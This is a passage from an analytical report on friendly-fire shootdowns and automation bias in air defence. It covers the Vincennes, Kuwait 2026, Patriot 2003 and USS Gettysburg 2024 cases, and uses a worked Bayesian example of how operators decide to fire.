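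Crowe's office then endorsed Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), placing the shootdown in the context of the Stark attack and arguing that Iran bore the main responsibility. When the Secretary of Defense approved the report, he sent U.S. Central Command, the joint command for the region, a memorandum calling for an administrative censure to be withdrawn.

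*Tragedy Without Blame*, an editorial in the Los Angeles Times, noted that some people doubted whether every decision aboard the ship had been prudent. It also took the Navy's likely study of crew stress as a tacit admission that things had gone wrong. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee planned a separate investigation.

An officer comparing the Stark and Vincennes cases could conclude that holding fire was riskier for a career than firing. The Stark's captain and weapons officer lost their careers, while the Vincennes investigation ended with the withdrawal of a censure. Said's review of the Kabul strike did not recommend discipline either. But the Stark's dead were the captain's own sailors, and the Navy faulted him for poor preparation as well as for not firing. Wrongful shots are also sometimes punished, as when an Iranian court gave a prison sentence to the commander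 of the Tor-M1 that shot down flight 752.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. U.S. Army investigators found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had left their bunkers after an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier.

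No operator had seen the drone and decided to hold fire. A lower firing threshold would have made no difference, because a crew can apply one only to tracks on its screen. Better sensors or closer defences might have helped. WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that soldiers told investigators the Army had turned down requests for a counter-drone system, and that the nearest Patriot battery was more than ten miles away and poorly suited to shooting down drones. Still, people could easily conclude from such an attack that they should fire sooner.

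Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait about 21 hours later, shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

Early reports pointed to a fighter, although CENTCOM's wording could suggest a missile battery on the ground. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with initial reports, said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) quotes that account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites separate sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably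 responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

These findings were preliminary. Yim (2026) noted in *A Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter jet caused the accidental downing* that Reuters could not verify the Journal's report when relaying it. In *Iran conflict 2026*, Binnie (2026) wrote in June that the claim that one aircraft had shot down all three was still uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which includes reports from September, still cites CENTCOM's March announcement for the three losses.

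One of the Journal's sources linked the mistake to fear, saying that Kuwaiti officials were already on edge from the drone attacks when radar showed aircraft approaching. The source said the shootdown came shortly after the strike that killed the six soldiers, although almost a day had passed. Attacks had continued in the meantime, so the Kuwaitis also had good reason to expect more hostile aircraft than usual.

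Iranian pilots gave another explanation on state television, saying that they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from F-5 fighters and that the raid had confused the Kuwaiti military into firing on the F-15Es. Binnie reports that they dated the raid to the second day of the war, but in local time the F-15Es went down on the third. If Iranian jets were nearby when the Kuwaiti pilot fired, an unidentified jet was more likely to be hostile than on an ordinary morning, and the pilot could have fired on weaker evidence without any change in the threshold for firing.

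A former U.S. Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots should first send an IFF challenge and then, if they get no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot added that a missing transponder signal did not justify attacking a jet that showed no hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF equipment on, or which checks the Kuwaiti pilot made.

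A fighter pilot can fly closer and look, which the operator of a missile battery cannot do, so the incident is not evidence of how ground operators respond to software labels. If one pilot did launch all three missiles, the three losses may come from a single mistaken belief about the whole formation, and would then count as one error in an estimate of how often people misidentify friendly aircraft.

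## How the three pressures combine in one engagement

In an engagement, the lack of time, the label on the screen and the fear of letting a threat through all affect the same decision. Combining the earlier figures in one example lets us estimate how much each pressure contributes. The software labels a track hostile, and such labels are right 72% of the time. The operator considers a missed threat four times as bad as a wrongful shot, so the threshold for firing is a 20% probability that the track is hostile. The operator has nine seconds to decide and finishes an independent check in that time in 40% of engagements.

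Suppose the operator checks the track by sending a coded challenge over a channel that, unlike ordinary IFF, the classification rules do not use. Friendly aircraft answer it 90% of the time, and hostile aircraft answer convincingly 1% of the time.

### Working through the example

Of the 68 tracks labelled hostile in the earlier example, 49 are hostile, and we assume for simplicity that the other 19 are all friendly aircraft. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after the check.

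| What the operator knows | Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks | Chance that the track is hostile | Best choice with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 49 | 19 | 72% | Fire |
| The label and a friendly reply | 0.5 | 17.1 | 3% | Hold fire |
| The label and no reply | 48.5 | 1.9 | 96% | Fire |

The label alone justifies firing. If a wrongful shot counts as 1 and a missed threat as 4, firing on all 68 tracks results in 19 wrongful shots and a penalty of 19, while holding fire on all 68 misses 49 threats, for a penalty of 196. The lack of a reply confirms the decision to fire, but a friendly reply reverses it.

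An operator without any bias therefore fires on a mislabelled friendly aircraft in two situations. In 60% of cases the check is unfinished when the window is about to close, and the operator fires on the label. In another 4% the operator finishes the check but the aircraft is one of the 10% that do not answer:

0.60 + (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.64.

The operator authorises fire on 64% of the mislabelled friendly aircraft, or about 12 of the 19, without misjudging anything. Under the same policy, the operator misses only 0.4% of the hostile tracks that the software labelled correctly.

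Friendly replies arrive in time for 36% of the mislabelled aircraft (0.40 × 0.90). If the operator disregards one in ten of those replies because the screen shows "hostile", the total rises by 3.6 percentage points to 67.6%.

### A justified low threshold and automation bias

Out of every 100 wrongful authorisations by this biased operator, about 89 happen because the check was unfinished, six because a friendly aircraft did not answer and five because the operator disregarded a reply. Only the last five involve automation bias. In the other 95, the operator gave the label the weight it deserved and fired because the expected harm from holding fire was greater.

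Removing the bias would therefore prevent few of these shots, but giving operators more time would prevent many. The next table uses the completion rates from the earlier time budget and adds a last row for an operator who always finishes.

| Time available | Checks finished | Friendly aircraft fired on without bias | With one reply in ten disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 16% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
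| 9 seconds | 40% | 64.0% | 67.6% |
| 12 seconds | 69% | 37.9% | 44.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 10.0% | 19.0% |

Three more seconds would spare about a quarter of the mislabelled aircraft. Bias matters more as time pressure eases, because an operator must receive a reply before disregarding it. With no time limit, the same habit of disregarding one reply in ten almost doubles the number of wrongful shots.

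The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, though it is close to the 8.3% of wrong recommendations that West Point cadets were predicted to follow. The calculation also assumes that the check fails independently of the label. If the electrical fault that disabled a jet's transponder often disabled the second channel too, so that only half the mislabelled aircraft answered, an unbiased operator would fire on 80% of them.

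### When a wrongful shot is the worse error

If a wrongful shot is judged more than 2.58 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold for firing is above 72%, and the label alone no longer justifies the same shot.

Suppose the battery protects an empty depot beside a busy civilian airport, and its commander judges a wrongful shot four times as bad as a missed threat. The threshold is then 80%, so an unbiased operator fires only when a finished check brings no reply. This operator wrongly fires on 4% of the 19 mislabelled aircraft, or fewer than one, but lets through 30 of the 49 hostile tracks. Under the commander's weights, this is still better than firing on every unchecked label, because the weighted total of errors is about 33 instead of 49.

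If an operator at this battery still fires on 64% of the mislabelled aircraft, time and the commander's weights can no longer explain 60 of those percentage points. The operator may be overrating the label, treating a 72% chance as more than 80%, which is automation bias. Or the operator may know the label is doubtful but fear a missed threat more than the commander's weights allow.

Operators may also be following orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standard procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the resulting errors to decisions higher up in the organisation rather than to automation bias in the operator.

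Whether a low threshold is justified therefore depends on whose losses count. An operator can apply a personal threshold of 20% perfectly and still fire far too readily by the standard of a commander whose orders imply a threshold of 80%.

### Fear and the decision to start a check

The 64% figure assumes that the operator always starts the check and can abandon it in time to fire. But an operator absorbed in the check might miss the chance to fire, and that risk can make it sensible to skip the check.

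Finishing the check on all 68 tracks would reduce the total weighted harm from 19 to about 3.9. Because the operator finishes only 40% of the time, the average reduction is about 6.1. Letting the window close on all 68 would raise the total from 19 to 196, an increase of 177. Starting the check is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of accidentally missing the deadline is below about 3.4% (6.1 ÷ 177). For an operator who counts a missed threat as eight times as bad as a wrongful shot, the limit falls to 1.4%. An operator who skips every check because of this risk fires on all 19 friendly aircraft.

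At a ratio of about 35, the check becomes pointless, because even the 3% chance that the track is hostile after a friendly reply is enough to justify firing.

Experimental evidence that fear makes people search less is weaker than this reasoning might suggest. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, analysed data from 83 people who played a guessing game. The researchers told about half of them that they would give a filmed speech to a panel of judges afterwards, which made them more anxious. In each round, participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged which the factory mainly produced. One kind of factory earned them points and the other lost them points, whatever they answered.

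The anxious participants concluded on weaker evidence that they were in the losing factory, but they looked at about as many items as the others before deciding. In the study's computational model, the difference came from how quickly participants built up evidence for that conclusion, rather than from a belief they held at the start. This fits the possibility, raised by the Vincennes case, that fear changes how hostile a track seems as well as lowering the threshold.

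However, anxiety did not make participants less accurate overall. The calm group correctly identified 80% of the winning factories but only 72% of the losing ones, while the anxious group scored 76% and 77%. Anxiety seems to have removed a bias towards good news more than it created one towards bad news. The participants also had no deadline and waiting could not harm them, so the idea that an operator under attack would skip a check is an inference that the experiment did not test.

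### How the label affects the reading of a reply

An operator may give a reply too little weight without disregarding it entirely, which the calculation does not allow for. In the example, a friendly aircraft is 90 times as likely to answer as a hostile one. An operator with a 20% threshold will still fire if they think this ratio is below about ten, as they would if they believed that hostile aircraft answered convincingly 9% of the time instead of 1%. For a frightened operator with an 11% threshold, believing 4.4% would be enough, so a smaller misjudgement of the evidence could lead them to fire on an aircraft that has answered.

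The operator might be right to doubt the reply. If intelligence officers had reported that the enemy could copy the codes, a 9% estimate could be reasonable and firing would not show bias. Firing would show bias if the operator suspected that the enemy had copied the codes only because the track was labelled "hostile".

Research with air defence crews supports the idea that earlier information can change how operators interpret later information. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes studies of Patriot personnel, working alone and in pairs, in a simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas. They could reach different conclusions from the same information when it came in a different order. The latest item had more influence unless they could explain it away, in which case the earlier information did. An operator who can blame a friendly reply on copied codes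 or another aircraft nearby would therefore give more weight to the earlier information.

*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) examined a similar effect in hypothetical risky choices. Once people lean towards one option, they tend to judge new information as more favourable to it. A hostile label can make the operator lean towards firing before checking anything, but so would a human colleague's report. These studies support the general mechanism but do not show that a machine's label affects operators differently from a colleague's report.

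Time pressure may strengthen automation bias. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the weight participants gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under a ten-second countdown, but wrong advice overturned correct estimates no more often. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether an operator would disregard friendly replies more often as the time to decide shortens.

### Repeated correct labels

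A run of correct labels may make an operator slower to start checking. If this reduces the share of finished checks from 40% to 20%, wrongful authorisations rise from 64% to 82% of mislabelled aircraft. That increase is five times the effect of disregarding one reply in ten. Some shots that seem to result from a lack of time could therefore result from automation bias earlier, when the operator was deciding whether to check.

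The experiments on complacency and on consistently accurate aids are better evidence for this effect than for the idea that fear prevents checking. But the hostile labels in the example would rarely create such a run by themselves. Each has a 72% chance of being right, so a crew that learned the truth after every label would see ten correct in a row only about 4% of the time. A long run is more likely to come from friendly labels.

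Checking less is sometimes sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people seek information according to its expected value and the time and effort needed to get it. By that standard, a hostile label is worth checking, because a completed check cuts the expected loss by about 80%. Skipping the check is hard to justify unless the operator risks missing the deadline.

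### Evidence for telling the causes apart

An investigator who knew only that an operator fired on a friendly aircraft nine seconds after the software labelled it hostile could not tell these causes apart. The investigator would need logs showing when the proposal appeared, when the operator began the check and whether a reply reached the screen before the shot. They would also need the software's error rate for tracks of that kind, the share of tracks that were hostile at the time, and how much weight the commander's orders gave to each kind of error. Logs from earlier engagements could show whether the operator had been checking less over time.

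The operator's own view of the track is harder to recover. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, assume that researchers know what a person would have decided before seeing the advice. They measure reliance only in cases where that decision differs from the advice, then compare the person's results with the best that anyone could achieve from the same information. They call the loss from following the advice too often or too seldom reliance loss, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases discrimination loss.

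Suppose the software labels 20 tracks hostile that an operator would have called friendly, and the available evidence shows that the label is correct for eight of them. Following the label on eight tracks is then the right amount of reliance. But if only four of the tracks the operator chooses are hostile, the operator fires on four friendly aircraft and lets four threats through. These errors are all discrimination loss, and telling the operator to trust the software less would reduce the wrongful shots only by risking more missed threats.

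Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed this, but found that it hurt participants' performance little compared with accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

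In semi-automatic mode the operator usually sees the label before judging the track, so the logs contain no earlier judgement to compare with the label. An investigator could replay the track to other crews in a simulator, hiding the label from some of them. Varying the time limit and what the battery defends would show how much the decision depended on each.

Comparing total wrongful shots would require about 2,700 mislabelled tracks in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 64% from one of 67.6% at the 5% significance level. Looking only at completed checks that brought a friendly reply would require far fewer cases, because an unbiased operator with a 20% threshold never fires after such a reply. If operators disregarded one in ten of these replies, 30 cases would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one shot.

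Researchers could also estimate how the label affected the operator's use of evidence by fitting a model to response times from many decisions. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes one such model, which Strickland and colleagues developed for automated aids, such as those that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts. A single shootdown would not provide enough data to fit this kind of model.

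Investigators can be biased too, because they know that the aircraft was friendly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as worse when the outcome was bad, even though they had all the information the decision maker had. Reviewers could guard against this by judging the operator's decision alongside decisions from similar engagements in which the track was hostile, before learning which was which.

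## Patriot in 2003: crews trained to trust the system

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. British and American boards of inquiry investigated the shootdowns, so the two engagements allow a comparison of the causes discussed so far. Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that it had no air defence role. Neither crew was looking for aircraft, and in both cases the software reported a missile.

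### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it.

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence on its own authority, and the board found that the crew had complied with them.

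The label already depended on the lack of a reply, so the unanswered challenge added little evidence. Waiting would have been a better check. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could also have asked someone with a wider view. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, but they had a radio relay through a nearby battery with voice and data links to battalion headquarters. The Ministry of Defence does not say whether they tried to use it.

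According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. The board's figure is better supported because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. The two may also have counted from different moments. If the board is right, the crew had more than six times the nine-second window. An operator working at the pace of the earlier time budget would almost always have finished a check in that time, so lack of time would explain little of what happened.

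The board listed eight contributory factors. One was Patriot's firing doctrine and training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Another was the Tornado's route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The Tornado's crew could not follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF because they did not know theirs had failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

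### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and its pilot attacked the radar in response, as Fox News reported in *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Nobody was hurt.

By then, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley reports that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The software could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

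In early April, the software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference from radar. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from the battalion's control post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

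The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. It searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a unit to get permission from outside, though he gives no figure for the time available. The Army's board of inquiry nevertheless concluded that the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The board's reports were classified, so outsiders cannot check what evidence it thought the director had missed.

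Accounts also differ on what the software got wrong. The Defense Science Board says the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, the software created a track for an object that did not exist, and the interceptor then found the aircraft by itself. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If the radars produced this ghost track while following the F/A-18, both descriptions are partly right, but neither Hawley nor *Machine Failing* establishes that they did.

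In either version, nobody knowingly approved the shot. The director believed a false track, which is a commission error, but the pilot died because the director misunderstood what the system would do next. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Of the two shootdowns, only the Tornado fits that description, so it is much better evidence on why operators authorise fire on a misclassified track.

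### Two of eleven engagements

U.S. Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley gives as 18%. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

The 18% is a share of engagements, not the share of tracked friendly aircraft that Patriot misidentified. Other denominators give very different results.

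| Group | Friendly aircraft hit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All U.S. Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% |

The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, including those of other coalition countries. If every unit had tracked every sortie, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The true number was lower because no unit could see the whole theatre, but the Board still put the possible observations "in the millions". The Board argued that with so many observations, even a very small chance of failure could produce a shootdown.

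The 18% is also a poor guide to the risk in a future war because it comes from so few engagements. Even if each engagement carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

The middle rows of the table are more relevant to trust. When crews engaged something the software called a ballistic missile, the software was right nine times out of ten. The only time they engaged something it called an anti-radiation missile, the target was a Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but the two labels clearly could deserve different levels of trust. An instruction to trust the system as a whole gave crews no way to treat the two labels differently.

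That trust also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged that at least eight, and probably all nine, of the engagements of real ballistic missiles had succeeded. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### Hawley's study for the Army

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He was already worried about what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff at Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Hawley later set out their explanation, a chain of causes that began years before the war.

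He calls the first cause undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated functions without working out what this would leave for people to do. Operators had to handle whatever the software could not, but designers and testers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether anyone could do them reliably.

The software's faults made this worse. A series of operational tests had found that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later upgrades, and neither operator training nor battle procedures covered it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. Meanwhile, developers pursued technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence.

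Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 then gave its users more confidence than the tests justified. Hawley describes a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users continued to believe the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

Training reinforced that belief. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up their equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. The Army then tested them on the same routines, so a crew could pass every test without ever having to decide whether a label was wrong. That explains how the RAF's board could call the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, while the Army's board said the system was "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited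 standard".

The Army added to the problem by tending to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the van from which a battery fights and in the battalion's control post. Hawley does not say how experienced the people on duty during the two shootdowns were.

He concludes that all this created the conditions for automation bias before the first Patriot was fired. He warns against blaming the operators too much, since designers, trainers and commanders made the decisions that shaped their behaviour. His team recommended redesigning the system around effective human control and developing crews with more expertise.

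The study is stronger on the Army's failures before the war, for which it could draw on tests and training practices, than on what the operators were thinking. Vane had asked for a broad explanation instead of another reconstruction of each engagement, and had suggested excessive trust as an explanation before the work began. The team also had no comparable crews with different training. But Hawley's explanation was not simply hindsight, because he had warned of the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. Hawley recounts that one of the Army's lead technical investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. He had predicted the kind of error, though not when or how often it would occur.

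By inference, a learned classifier could lead to the same problem if developers knew its weak points and crews did not.

### The Defense Science Board's recommendations

The Defense Science Board similarly called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said that operators had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's main actions, which would require changes to software, displays and training. According to Hawley, the full report also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

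The Board saw problems beyond operators' trust in the system. It told the Pentagon to find and fix the faults in Mode 4 IFF, give air defence units a better shared picture of the sky and protect returning aircraft with measures such as safe corridors. Each of these measures would have helped even a crew that judged every label correctly. The Board could not understand why no one had permanently fixed Mode 4's known problems.

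### Army and Navy practice

If Army training and culture encouraged trust in Patriot, a force with different practices might use similar automation differently. Kahn and colleagues test this by comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has nearly the same modes.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default mode | Training and doctrine preferred decisions by people |
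| People | Two people in a van could conduct an engagement | Several qualified officers and sailors helped to identify a track |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment could fail, and responsibility placed on the crew |

The detail about the van comes from Hawley and the rest from Kahn and colleagues, who conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour human ones. The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown, in which the crew misread correct data.

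The comparison shows that forces can use similar software differently, but it is weak evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues rely partly on manuals, which describe what crews should do. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so its warnings may not match what that ship's crew had learned. The two systems also had different jobs. The Army's 2002 manual justified automatic engagement on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond, and a Navy crew facing the same missiles might also have chosen automatic engagement.

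### Rival explanations

Faulty IFF and broad classification rules explain why the software mislabelled the Tornado, but not why the crew accepted the label. The RAF's board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot, and tighter criteria might have done so too. These faults also cannot explain the F/A-18 case if the software was following a ghost track, because there would have been no aircraft at that position to answer an IFF challenge.

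The battery's isolation is a stronger alternative explanation to automation bias, because the crew could not have ignored evidence it never received. The RAF's board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF. Isolation may also have contributed to the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Still, the crew had about a minute in which to seek more evidence, either by using the radio relay or by continuing to watch the track.

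The crew may also have fired because they feared missing a real threat. They believed a missile was heading for their own radar, so they had reason to fire even if they thought the label might be wrong. But this fear is a better reason to fire at the last safe moment than to fire early, although an early shot could leave time for a second if the first missed. The board does not say how much of the minute remained when the crew fired, so we cannot tell whether they could usefully have waited longer.

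Alternatively, the crew may simply have done as they were told. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin would then attribute the error to the organisation. This fits the Tornado case well. The Army taught crews to trust the system, did not pass on what it knew about misclassified tracks, and gave them rules that allowed them to fire. The crew seem to have given the label more weight than it deserved, which is automation bias as defined here, but they had little reason to know the label was unreliable. If they had doubted it and fired because doctrine required it, the result would have looked the same.

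*Machine Failing* attributes Patriot's problems to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements first, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators try it only near the end, when major changes are expensive. *Machine Failing* traces the problems to at least 1985, when Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, won a contract to modernise the software. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

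This account explains how known faults could survive for so long. It explains the ghost track less well, since *Machine Failing* concedes that this fault might have been hard to discover during development. The account is compatible with Hawley's explanation and relies heavily on his work. Poor procurement can leave a system with faults, and automation bias can then stop a crew from noticing one.

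The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Still, the evidence on the Tornado supports dividing responsibility among several faults. The IFF failure and broad classification rules produced the wrong label, the crew's isolation removed the easiest way to correct it, and training and doctrine encouraged them to act on it quickly. Automation bias plausibly describes the crew's quick action on the label, but correcting their judgement alone would have left the other faults in place.

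### What changed and what did not

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the U.S. Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for every engagement. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles and says it effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction was never tested against them during the war. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

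The Army later replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators using this setting must explicitly consent to each engagement. This would address the mistake in the F/A-18 case, where an order to prepare the launchers also released a missile. The setting alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down chose to fire.

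The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. He also recommended modifying the Tornado to display a cockpit warning whenever its IFF failed. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The Army also tried an arrangement closer to the Navy's. It added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fights. An operational test combined this centre with new software, PDB-6, meant to correct many of the faults found in 2003. According to Hawley, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. This discouraging result does not prove that the centre was a bad idea, because the unit had trained for the test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 without reaching its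 performance goals, and poor preparation could have hidden any benefit.

Hawley's team was under great pressure to support the software's conditional release on the promise of later fixes. An Army evaluation found that operators needed more training for PDB-6 than the standard at the time provided. Armed Forces Journal reported in 2011 that the head of the Pentagon's test office had reached the same conclusion about a later version of Patriot.

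The difficulty was partly administrative. If a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator could also inform the commands responsible when a test exposed poor training, but it judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. The Army could therefore keep improving the equipment while the crews' training fell further behind.

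By 2017, Hawley could report some progress. The Army accepted that Patriot was not always right, had added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Training also covered incidents like those of 2003. But training was not substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

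## USS Gettysburg in 2024: a crew unaware of its system's faults

The Navy's doctrine favoured human judgement over automatic engagement, but on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024 the Aegis crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly aircraft in about a minute. They shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. Both people aboard the downed jet ejected and survived. The crew took the jets for missiles. The ship's screens showed them as "unknown", whereas software had labelled the Tornado hostile in 2003.

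### A cruiser that had sailed little with its carrier

Gettysburg's captain was the air defence commander for the Truman's strike group, the warships and aircraft that operate with the carrier. But his ship had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser joined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown.

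*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) points to a split in responsibilities. The commander on Gettysburg controlled the group's missile defence, while an officer on the carrier controlled the defending fighters. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air defence staff attending the rehearsal for the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

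The cruiser's equipment was also unreliable. Ubirata Online, reposting an account by Business Insider, says the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to exchange and match tracks early in the deployment. Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF failures a day during the week before the shootdown. IFF failed five more times in the last five hours, and the ship did not report these failures to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF.

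### The night of the shootdown

The strike group attacked Houthi positions on the evening of 21 December, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group then spent several hours defending itself against anti-ship missiles and drones. A U.S. official told TWZ that the group shot down two missiles and two drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

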